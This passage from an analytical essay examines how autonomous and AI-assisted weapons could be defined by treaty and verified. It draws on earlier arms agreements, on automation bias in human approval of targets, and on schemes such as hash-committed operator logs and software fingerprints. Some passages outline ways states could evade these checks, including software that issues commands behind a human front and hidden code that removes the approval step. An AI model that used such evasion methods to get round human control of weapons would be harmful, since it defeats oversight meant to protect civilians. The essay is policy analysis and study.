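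O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Nobody can infer the review time from this rate, because many people worked in parallel and prepared some of the targets long before. But reviewing 1,000 targets carefully, at an hour each, would occupy 125 people for an eight-hour shift. Kahn and colleagues note that twenty people in an American unit, using Maven, had earlier matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In an eight-hour shift, twenty people could spend less than ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, even if only one person reviewed each.

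Neither a typical behavioural rule nor a typical technical one fits the Minab strike well. A cruise missile sent to a fixed target that people approved is not an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC's proposed limits would not apply. A rule on machine learning would probably cover Maven, but testing how well a network recognises vehicles would not reveal that a database entry was ten years out of date. A duty to check every target against recent images before a strike would address the reported failure more directly, whatever software the military used.

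### Telling effective control from a pressed button

A person has formal control if an attack cannot go ahead until they approve it. Their control is effective only if they would also refuse when there was good reason to. To do that, they need enough time, some information from sources other than the machine, the authority to refuse, and the willingness to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study of public attitudes to military AI, warns that time pressure and complexity may make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". If the reports about Minab are accurate, somebody in the American military had the right information, but the people approving targets either did not receive it or did not take the time to look at it.

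A log of approvals shows only formal control. Armies could record or test at least three other things.

The simplest measure of human control is decision time. If checking a target properly means opening a recent satellite picture, and this takes three minutes, a typical approval time of twenty seconds shows that operators usually skip this check. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that the operator checked the target, since they may have been doing something else. Logging whether the operator opened the picture would help.

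Another is the refusal rate. If operators refuse wrong suggestions with probability *c* and correct ones with probability *r*, their overall refusal rate is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

If operators refuse none of thousands of suggestions, that is a bad sign unless the software is nearly perfect. Other refusal rates are ambiguous. Suppose 2 per cent of suggestions are wrong and operators refuse 2 per cent of all suggestions. They may be catching every error and refusing nothing else, or they may be refusing at random and catching one error in fifty.

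Testers can settle this by planting false targets in an exercise, which measures *c* directly. They mix suggestions they know to be wrong with real ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operators refuse. Holbrook and colleagues, and Horowitz and Kahn, did much the same when they gave participants wrong advice. The 3/*n* rule for clean trials applies too, so a crew that refuses all of 60 planted targets probably accepts fewer than 5 per cent of that kind. The false targets have to resemble the mistakes the system really makes, so a school with a military label in the database would be a useful test.

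| What to measure | Clear warning sign | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approvals faster than any real check | A slow operator may not be checking |
| Refusal rate | Almost no refusals despite known errors | Refusals may hit correct suggestions |
| Planted false targets | Operators approve many of them | Crews may be more careful in an exercise |

Militaries do not appear to publish any of these figures for operations. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, an army does not know *e*, which makes a refusal rate almost impossible to interpret.

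These measurements matter more when the software is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a network is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its wary operators catch 60 per cent of the errors, so that 4 per cent of suggestions become wrong attacks. A better network is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but its operators relax and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, so wrong attacks fall to 0.8 per cent. If the army then moves to unfamiliar terrain and the better network's error rate rises to 10 per cent, the relaxed operators will let through 8 per cent, twice as many as the wary operators did. Human approval therefore gives little protection against distribution shift unless someone warns the operators that conditions have changed.

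### Training, interfaces and limits set in advance

Defenders of human control can reply that armies can train their operators. The West Point results support this. A rule could require crews to pass a test with planted false targets, just as pilots must pass flight checks. Such a test would be more informative than a certificate of attendance, particularly if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge of AI can increase trust in it.

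Better interfaces may also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. The first measure may not be enough, because in all the experiments on targets described above, people gave their own answer before they received any advice, and many still abandoned it. Letting operators check the evidence again after they see the advice looks more promising.

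The reports about Minab suggest another limit of design. If the targeting software did warn staff about old intelligence, another warning would probably not have saved the school. A stricter design would block a target until someone recorded a fresh check, and would require a senior officer to sign any exception. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software may well be better than a tired analyst at noticing a new wall, but its findings will matter only if the people approving targets have to act on them.

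The strongest defence of behavioural rules is that many of them, such as limits on area and time, do not depend on last-second approval. If a commander sends weapon B over empty desert for thirty minutes, nobody has to spot a mistake on a screen. Applied to weapon C, the same limits would give an inattentive operator fewer chances to approve an attack on a bus. When a Patriot-like system defends against fast missiles, the crew has only seconds to act, so keeping friendly aircraft out of the area may protect those aircraft better than asking the crew to concentrate harder.

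But these limits depend on the commander's knowledge of the area. The compound in Minab was a fixed target that planners could have examined without time pressure, and Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. They had far more time than the operator of weapon C, yet they seem to have relied on an old record. A rule that lets commanders exercise control in advance therefore also has to limit how old their information can be.

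## How earlier weapons treaties defined what they banned

Governments have had to choose between behavioural and technical definitions before. Six earlier agreements define weapons by what sets them off, how makers build them, what the makers intend, or how a state has tested them. Some definitions were much easier to evade than others, and some gave outsiders almost nothing to check. A treaty can also have problems unrelated to its wording, as the landmine treaty recently has.

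### Mines that a person sets off

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as any mine that is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and will injure, incapacitate or kill someone. The definition does not mention fuses or sensors, so it covers a mine with a pressure plate and would also cover one with a camera and a neural network. The ICRC wants to use nearly the same words for autonomous weapons that target people.

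The treaty covers a mine only if the victim sets it off, which the ICRC calls "victim" actuated. It therefore bans a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, if it has a tripwire, but not if a soldier fires it by remote control. Weapons B and C differ in a similar way. The distinction is more convincing for the Claymore, because the soldier usually has to watch the ground and notice the enemy, whereas C's operator may only react to a box on a screen.

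The longest dispute is about anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The treaty does not count a mine as anti-personnel merely because it has such a device, but it defines the device as one that reacts when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* records that campaigners have argued since negotiations ended in Oslo that, under these definitions, a mine that also explodes when someone disturbs it by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. The ICRC likewise notes that some anti-vehicle mines have such sensitive mechanisms that they work like anti-personnel mines.

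The word "designed" causes much of the trouble, because a maker can say that it designed a mine for lorries even if a skipping child can set it off. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* partly closes this gap by covering mines "designed, altered or intended" for a person to set off, so it also applies to a soldier who fits an anti-vehicle mine with a weaker spring.

The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, known as amended Protocol II, defines anti-personnel mines more loosely, as those "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. A maker could argue that a mine for both people and vehicles was primarily for vehicles. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Austria declared that "primarily" was included only to exempt anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. In 1997, the Mine Ban Treaty dropped the word and stated that exemption explicitly.

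States mostly check compliance by reading each other's reports. By 30 April each year, every member must report the number and types of mines it holds and has destroyed. The United Nations (2025) describes these reports as the main source of data on progress. A state that suspects another of a breach can request an explanation, which is due within 28 days. If the matter remains unclear, a majority of members can send up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice, though the host may shield sensitive equipment from them.

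It may be hard to establish through these procedures who laid a particular mine. On 3 December 2026, at the members' annual meeting, Cambodia rejected Thailand's repeated accusations that it had used anti-personnel mines, according to the Cambodian news site CEN. The two governments disagree about whether Cambodia used mines, so a clearer definition would not settle the dispute.

The definition has lasted well. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Armies can now scatter mines from drones (Human Rights Watch, 2025), and UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had done so. The treaty covers these mines without amendment because its definition does not depend on how a mine reaches the ground.

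Politics has damaged the Mine Ban Treaty more than its wording has. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). A vague definition might have let them stay and call their new mines something else, but the treaty's definition left little room for that. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The treaty still has 162 members, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Any strict treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way, whether its rules were behavioural or technical.

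### Reliability figures for mines

Amended Protocol II also contains the closest precedent for a technical rule. It permits anti-personnel mines but regulates how makers build them. Each mine must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. Mines that an army delivers from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft, must also meet two reliability limits:

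- at most 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days, thanks to a backup such as a battery that runs down.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines. After 30 days, as many as 1,000 may still be lying there intact, but after 120 days no more than ten may still work. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10 per cent of mines, the backup can fail in only 1 per cent of those:

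0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

An inspector can check the iron signal in a minute with one mine and a detector. Checking that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days is much harder. By the 3/*n* rule for trials with no failures, a tester would have to activate about 3,000 mines, wait 120 days and find that none still worked. Someone would also have to choose the soil and weather for the test. The protocol requires makers to design and construct the mines to meet these limits, so a mine that fails more often in frozen mud does not clearly violate the protocol.

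The protocol gives no outsider the right to run such a test. Members agree to consult each other and submit annual reports, which can cover the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds the reports filed since 2006.

The protocol also has several exceptions. Hand-laid mines do not have to self-destruct if soldiers fence and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. States could also postpone some of the requirements for older mines by up to nine years when they joined, and Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004.

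Amended Protocol II allows a mine that reliably switches itself off, but the Mine Ban Treaty bans the same mine because its victim still sets it off. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo that would let commanders decide where to use such "non-persistent" mines.

FCNL (2022), a Quaker lobby group in Washington, cites experts who warn that these mines' self-destruct mechanisms often fail. The campaign group Humanity & Inclusion says a modern mine that fails to self-destruct is as lethal as an old one. Even so, ten live mines are much less dangerous than 10,000. But the limit restricts the failure rate, not the number of mines, so an army that scattered a million compliant mines could leave 1,000 of them live after four months.

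### Counting and weighing cluster munitions

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) combines a broad ban with a technical exemption. It bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each, because these cover wide areas and many fail to explode until someone disturbs them later. It then exempts a weapon that has all of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
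- each weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object";
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for instance when a battery runs out.

Unlike amended Protocol II, the convention sets no failure rate. Anyone with one of the weapons can count and weigh its submunitions, and an engineer can open one to look for the electronics. A 2011 draft CCW protocol (United Nations digital library), which states did not adopt, would have exempted weapons listed in a technical annex and urged their owners to keep the share of unexploded munitions as low as possible.

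A recent case shows the advantage of requiring every feature. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges International Support to Clear Thai-Dropped M-Series Cluster Bomb Remnants* (2026) reports that Cambodian specialists found unexploded M42, M46 and M85 submunitions from fighting in 2025, and that such remnants have caused ten casualties. The agency belongs to the Cambodian state, which is a party to the dispute. Some versions of the M85 have a self-destruct fuse, and it is unclear whether these did. The convention's ban would cover them either way, because an M85 weighs far less than the 4 kg required for an exemption. Neither country had joined the convention when the fighting began, so the case does not show a gap in the definition.

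The convention's limits are also precise enough for makers to know exactly what they may build. Suppose a large drone carries nine 5 kg munitions that use the same network as weapon B, and each munition finds and attacks one vehicle and has both electronic safety features. The weapon appears to qualify for the exemption. Adding a tenth munition would make it illegal, even if the network never made a mistake.

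The requirement to detect a single target matters most for autonomous weapons. The drafters saw a sensor that picks out one object as a safeguard against scattering explosives at random, so they made a form of autonomous targeting a condition of the exemption. But they did not require the sensor to pick the right object. A submunition that mistakes a tractor for a tank has still detected and engaged a single target. The definition still works against the bomblets of 2008, but it gives civilians little protection from a munition whose software chooses the wrong target.

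### Lasers designed to blind

CCW Protocol IV defines the weapons it bans by what they were designed to do. States adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed", as their only combat function or as one of several, to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses.

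The protocol restricts lasers by the purpose they were built for, not by power or wavelength. According to the Federation of American Scientists, looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail. An army may use lasers for tasks such as measuring distances if it takes all feasible precautions against blinding people by accident. Two devices with the same beam can therefore have different legal status.

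The narrow wording probably helped win over the United States. In January 1995 an American delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the conference adopted the protocol. The final wording still allows lasers aimed at optical equipment, as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* notes, so it leaves a gap in protection for a soldier looking through binoculars.

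The protocol provides for no inspections. A lawyer conducting a national weapons review can read the design documents, but a foreign government usually cannot. A maker who wanted to blind people could therefore describe the weapon as a device for dazzling cameras. Armies do not seem to have used dedicated blinding lasers widely since 1995, which may be because of the ban or because they had little interest in such weapons. The protocol's wording does apply, without change, to lasers developed after 1995.

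China has cited the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model for a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because turning a laser rangefinder into a good blinding weapon may require different optics, while retraining an anti-vehicle munition to attack soldiers might require only new training images. Its maker could still truthfully say that it had designed the munition for vehicles.

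### Interceptors "tested in an ABM mode"

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Its negotiators had to deal with the problem that a missile built to shoot down aircraft might also be able to stop a nuclear warhead, and its owner could deny that it was meant to.

The treaty therefore used two criteria. An interceptor, launcher or radar counted if its owner had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Each side also promised not to test other missiles, launchers and radars in that way. A test in which one missile flew at another was harder to hide than a state's intentions.

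Neither side had inspectors on the other's territory. Each checked compliance using "national technical means", such as its own satellites and radars, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal anything from them. The Soviet delegation's view in May 1972 was that these means were enough to identify the existing test ranges, according to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists.

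The ABM Treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". More than six years later, the two sides agreed on a detailed definition in the *Agreed Statement* (1978) of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about compliance. An interceptor counted as tested in this mode if an ABM radar had guided it against a strategic missile, even if it missed. The target could be a practice missile, as long as it flew like a strategic one. An ordinary radar did not count merely because a missile had passed through its field of view. To avoid misunderstandings, both sides also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time.

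This definition was hard to apply to new technology. The 1978 statement was based on the assumption that radars would guide interceptors, and it left any that could work without ABM radars for later discussion. The treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. A separate understanding, described by NTI, required the two sides to discuss limits on future systems based on "other physical principles".

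In the 1980s Americans argued over whether the treaty allowed their government to test new defences in space. The restrictive reading treated the list of components as only an example, so the treaty's ban on developing or testing space-based systems applied to every technology. *Weighing the Evidence*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended the broad reading, under which the treaty treated newer technologies differently and allowed such tests. The restrictive reading fits the word "currently" better, but the separate understanding on future systems gave the broad reading some support.

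Defences against shorter-range missiles caused another dispute, because the faster ones began to resemble ABM systems. The Acronym Institute records that the United States and Russia signed agreements in New York in 1997 that addressed part of this dispute with numerical limits, including a maximum speed of 5 km per second and a maximum range of 3,500 km for target missiles. The agreements never took effect. In 2002 the United States left the treaty because it wanted a nationwide defence, which the treaty clearly forbade. The withdrawal was therefore political, but the earlier disputes were partly about the treaty's definition, which worked best for the radar-guided interceptors its drafters knew.

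### Chemicals defined by what they are for

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a purpose-based ban with technical lists. Under its definitions, published by the convention's inspection body, the OPCW, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, regardless of how or where it is made. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

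Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban based on intention if they had no physical evidence to judge it by. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore accepts a permitted purpose as a defence only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not ten tonnes.

The lists, called schedules, identify toxic chemicals and their ingredients for inspection and other checks, but they do not set the limits of the ban. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, says that an unlisted chemical is still a chemical weapon if someone intends it as one. Chlorine, for example, is not on the schedules because waterworks and factories need it, but an army that drops it on a town breaks the convention.

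The definition of a production facility also goes beyond the lists. It covers equipment for making any of the most dangerous listed chemicals, as well as unlisted ones that could serve as weapons, if permitted uses in the country where the equipment is located need no more than a tonne of the unlisted chemical a year. A maker therefore cannot avoid the definition simply by inventing a chemical that is not on the lists.

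The study guide puts the world's declared stockpile of chemical weapons at 72,304 tonnes. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, states must submit destruction plans and pay for the OPCW to verify the work. By 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a new kind of weapon, a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the convention's schedules. The general ban still covered it, whereas a ban on scheduled chemicals alone could have left a legal loophole. In 2019 members added agents of this type to the schedules so that routine checks would apply to them.

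The exception for law enforcement has caused more trouble. Article I, reproduced by NTI, forbids riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use them. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. States then argued for years about whether the exception should cover such drugs. The convention also cannot stop a member from cheating, even when the definition is clear. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria used chlorine after it joined in 2013, which the definition clearly covered.

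### What changes when the weapon is software

A 5 kg submunition's weight will not change, but an army can load new code into weapon B overnight. The table shows how each treaty's approach could be adapted to autonomous weapons and what a software update could change.

| Model | A similar rule for autonomous weapons | What an overnight update could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | No weapons that people set off | Whether the weapon reacts to people |
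| Amended Protocol II | A maximum error rate | The error rate |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Limits on number, weight and battery life | None of these |
| Protocol IV | No weapons specifically designed to attack without approval | Whether the weapon waits for approval |
| ABM Treaty | Limits on any type tested in attacks without approval | Whether the tested version is still in use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A general ban on attacks without adequate human control, plus a list of methods that need extra checks | Whether the weapon uses a listed method |

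Physical limits carry over best to autonomous weapons, and they can enforce some behavioural rules. The cluster munitions convention defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component, such as a battery. If a loitering munition's battery lasts forty minutes, no software update can keep it in the air for nine hours, and an engineer can measure the battery's capacity without seeing the code. But no comparable component can enforce a rule against attacking buses.

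Error rates carry over less well. Mines of the same type use the same fuse, so a test from five years ago still gives useful information about them, apart from the effects of age. Test results for weapon B go out of date much sooner because the army can retrain the weapon's network.

The ABM Treaty's approach is much less useful for autonomous weapons because their tests are harder to observe. Satellite images might show a drone hitting an old tank on a range, but not whether an operator pressed "confirm", so weapons B and C would look the same. Developers can also test a network indoors on recorded video. Counting a whole type is still useful, though. If any version of a munition has attacked without approval, a treaty could cover every munition with the same hardware, and its owner could not avoid the rule by adding a confirm button in the next update. The Geneva definition's phrase "capable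 of" may have a similar effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for combining the two kinds of rule. A treaty could define its bans and limits by function and human control, and an annex could list methods that trigger extra tests, such as neural networks that help to choose targets. The general rules would cover a new method from the start, and states could add it to the annex later without reopening the definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' machine-learning trigger would fit better in such an annex than in the definition of an autonomous weapon, provided the annex also covered weapons like C.

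The comparison is weakest on quantities. Ten tonnes of nerve agent require a factory and are hard to justify, but anyone with weapon B's network can copy it onto thousands of munitions. The number of copies doesn't show what the network attacks. The training data may be better evidence of purpose. An army that says its munition attacks only tanks would have trouble explaining 100,000 pictures labelled "soldier", unless it could show that it used them to train the network not to attack soldiers.

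## What an outside inspector could check

Weapons B and C may differ only in a software setting that determines whether the munition waits for an operator's approval. A lorry burnt out in an attack will look the same either way. Sauer (2021) writes in *Stepping back from the brink* that nobody can tell by inspecting a weapon from the outside how much it depends on human input.

Earlier arms control relied heavily on counting, but a count of munitions cannot distinguish B from C. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, but a software setting emits no comparable signal.

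A ban on all armed drones, including weapon D, would be the easiest rule to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer such a ban for this reason but thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. Soldiers can also tape a grenade to a hobby drone, so the absence of a bomb bay is weaker evidence than it used to be that a drone is unarmed. Rivals who want a narrower rule need other evidence of compliance, and each way of getting it has a different weakness.

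### Watching a trial

Observers at a test range could put a decoy tank in front of weapon C, jam its radio link and see whether it attacks. An attack would show that it can attack without approval. If it waits, they have learned only that this copy waited on this occasion, because its owner can change the setting after they leave or prepare a special version for their visit.

Trials are better for checking physical limits, such as how long a battery keeps a munition in the air, but poor for checking technical rules. A munition that recognises tanks in camera images almost certainly uses machine learning, but nobody watching it fly can tell whether its network is frozen or still learning. Trials can also reveal sensitive information. If observers ask to see the weapon tried against tanks under five kinds of camouflage net, they will learn which net best hides a tank from it.

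In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accept that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one might take only a software switch. But they argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add that routine inspections of factories, bases and test sites, together with each state's own intelligence, should reveal any violation big enough to be a strategic threat.

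This argument is weaker than it was in 2013, because an army at war can now collect video every day from human-controlled munitions, test its neural networks on the footage, and prepare an autonomous mode without holding any suspicious trials.

### Logs of operators' commands

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check after an attack whether a person ordered it. They developed the idea for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban, and Altmann's 2024 version adds some details. It works as follows:

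1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device called a "glass box", because its design is public, computes a short code from this record and stores it with the time.
3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
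4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, while the state keeps the full records.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and computes the codes again.

The code is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a standard formula *H* produces from a file of any length. If *r* is the original record, the inspectors hold

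*h* = *H*(*r*)

If a state later edits even one bit of the record, the edited version will produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the video from *h*. The state therefore commits to one version of events at the time of the attack without showing it to anyone.

A matching code proves that the record has not changed, and the time stamps can show that a command came before the shot, but neither proves that a person gave the command. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving this is difficult, and propose physical keys that each operator and commander must guard. A determined cheat could still have software issue the commands while an actor sits at the controls. A real operator might also approve everything without thinking, though the records would at least let inspectors calculate decision times.

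Missing records are a bigger problem than false ones. Suppose a state logs 10,000 attacks and the records of 100 show no human command. If inspectors examine 300 records at random, the chance that they find at least one of these is about

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

But the sample comes only from the attacks that the state logged, so a drone without a glass box would never appear in it. Inspectors could ask for the record of an explosion that witnesses reported, and a state that could not produce one would have to explain why, though it might blame artillery or the other side. Altmann also suggests looking for indirect signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

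Loitering munitions complicate the scheme because they destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before they strike. Jamming may prevent this, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. This is less of a problem for weapon C, which needs a working link to receive approval anyway. The station could log the approval, and only the last seconds of the flight would be missing from the record.

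The scheme would reveal fairly little. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the codes, but the time stamps would show when and how often the state attacks. Altmann would delay releasing full records until they no longer matter to the fighting, probably for not much longer than a year.

Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, since armies already record remotely controlled attacks. But he says researchers still need to build and test the system, study ways of cheating it, and work out the rules for weapons that destroy themselves. Although he designed the system for a ban on autonomous weapons, similar logs could help verify the ICRC's limits. For weapon A, a sealed record of the launch time, the search area and the moment of attack would show whether the crew had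 kept to a thirty-minute limit.

### Reading the software

An inspector with access to weapon C's software could look for the instruction that makes it wait. Altmann thinks that armed forces would find this far too intrusive and that it would prove little even if they agreed, because they could upload different software as soon as the inspector left.

The inspector might also miss something in the version on the screen, because no single tool can check all possible software. Englert and colleagues point to software with hidden functions, such as the Michelangelo virus, which stayed inactive until a certain date. A few lines of code in weapon C could likewise remove the need for approval on the first day of a war. Short, simple code for the approval step would reduce this risk, but inspectors would have to persuade the owner to write it that way.

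Technical rules are easier for an outside inspector to check. Someone reading the software can usually see whether it loads a file of several million parameters and whether anything rewrites that file in flight. That is enough to apply a rule that covers systems using machine learning, or a ban on learning after deployment, at least to the copy inspected. Finding out what the network will attack is much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that methods for interpreting networks are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

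Model inspection also exposes the most valuable secrets, including the parameters that an enemy could use to design patterns like Woo and Lee's.

### Fingerprints of approved software

A hash can also serve as a fingerprint for software. Inspectors examine one copy thoroughly, record its hash, and later compare it with the hashes of the software in stored munitions. If they match, the software is the same and nobody has to read it again. This partly solves Altmann's problem that a new version could be uploaded after the inspection, because the new version would have a different hash.

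The fingerprint has to cover the settings as well as the program. If the instruction to wait for approval is in a separate file that the hash leaves out, B and C will have identical fingerprints. The method would not work for a munition that its owner may lawfully use in both modes, since the approved software would already include the autonomous mode.

Fingerprints are particularly useful for checking rules about changes to a model. If an army retrains weapon B overnight, the hash of its parameters changes even if the new network behaves almost identically. A treaty could require states to register each new hash along with the date of its weapons review. Inspectors would then know how often an army updates its weapon, but not what the updates do. For a drone that returns to base, inspectors could also compare the hash of *θ* before and after a flight to see whether it learned on the way.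 This comparison would not detect a weapon that adapts through its memory while *θ* stays fixed.

All this depends on the drone reporting its software's fingerprint, or hash, correctly. A security chip can compute the hash whenever the software starts and sign it with a secret key, which is called attestation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that industry and universities develop hardware security features like these for AI chips. But a drone's owner can take it apart in a laboratory and try to extract the key. More simply, the owner can leave the chip in place and add a second computer that flies the drone, so inspectors would have to check the wiring as well as the code.

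*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how such devices might work in military systems. If the devices only verify, a state can stop the checks and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides want it and each can retaliate in kind. Devices that enforce a rule would give stronger guarantees, because breaking the rule would require physical tampering.

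For example, engineers could design weapon C's fuse to arm only after it received an approval signed with an operator's key. New targeting software would not turn C into B, because the fuse would still need that approval. This is a behavioural rule built into hardware, and one of the few that engineers could translate exactly into a technical check. But an enemy who discovered a flaw in the lock might disable every munition that used it, so a government would hesitate to install a lock that its rival had helped to design.

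### Captured drones

Drones that crash or fail to explode give investigators evidence that the owner did not choose to show them. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian strike drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. The drone's computer was a Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a commercial processor suited to running neural networks. Ukrainian examiners had earlier reported an older Nvidia module in the Lancet, another Russian drone.

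A processor like this shows what a drone could do, not what it did. Weapons B and C would both contain one, and some drones use theirs only to navigate when satellite signals are jammed. To learn more, investigators have to recover the software. They could then run the network on their own pictures to find out roughly what the drone would attack, including whether it reacts to people. An approval step in the code would be good evidence that the drone was Weapon C, although the owner might have used a different setting on other drones. An owner can prevent most of this analysis by encrypting the memory or making the drone erase it before impact.

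Forensics would work much better if states had registered hashes (digital fingerprints) of their approved software. Investigators could then hash any software they recovered and check it against the register. Suppose 5 per cent of a state's drones carried unregistered software. If investigators recovered readable memory from 60 drones, and these were a fair sample, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

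Captured drones might not be a fair sample, because a drone that needs no radio link is less likely to be brought down by jamming. The investigators may also work for the enemy, which could tamper with the evidence or publish only what suits it. Independent examiners would need early access and a record of who had handled each drone. An advantage of the method is that the owner does not have to disclose anything the enemy has not already captured.

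### Limits on processors and communications

A treaty could also restrict the hardware. Inspectors can identify a processor by opening the drone, and if it is too weak to run an image-recognition network, the drone cannot be B or C. But a limit on processors would not cover weapon A, whose matching rule needs very little computing. It would also be hard to set the limit low enough to rule out image recognition, because the networks can be small. The smallest version of YOLO11, a detector from the same family as one that Liezenga and colleagues tested, has about 2.6 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 5 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

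Small networks also escape most of the verification schemes that researchers have designed for advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, but for rules on large-scale development and deployment. A rough calculation shows how far weapon B is from that scale. The small YOLO11 model needs about 6.5 billion operations to process one image, and training takes about three times as many. With 100,000 images and 500 passes through them, the total is

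3 × 6.5 × 10^9 × 10^5 × 500 ≈ 10^18 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, ten million times as many as B's network needs. Someone could train B's network on a single desktop computer, so monitoring data centres would not reveal the training.

Checks on the device itself, such as attestation, suit drones better, as do inspections of the places where they are built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years, but warns that political will and the loss of secrecy are major obstacles. That rating concerns weapons of mass destruction, which need distinctive facilities. An inspector at a drone factory could record the processors, radios and batteries going into each model,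 but not the software that soldiers will load at the front.

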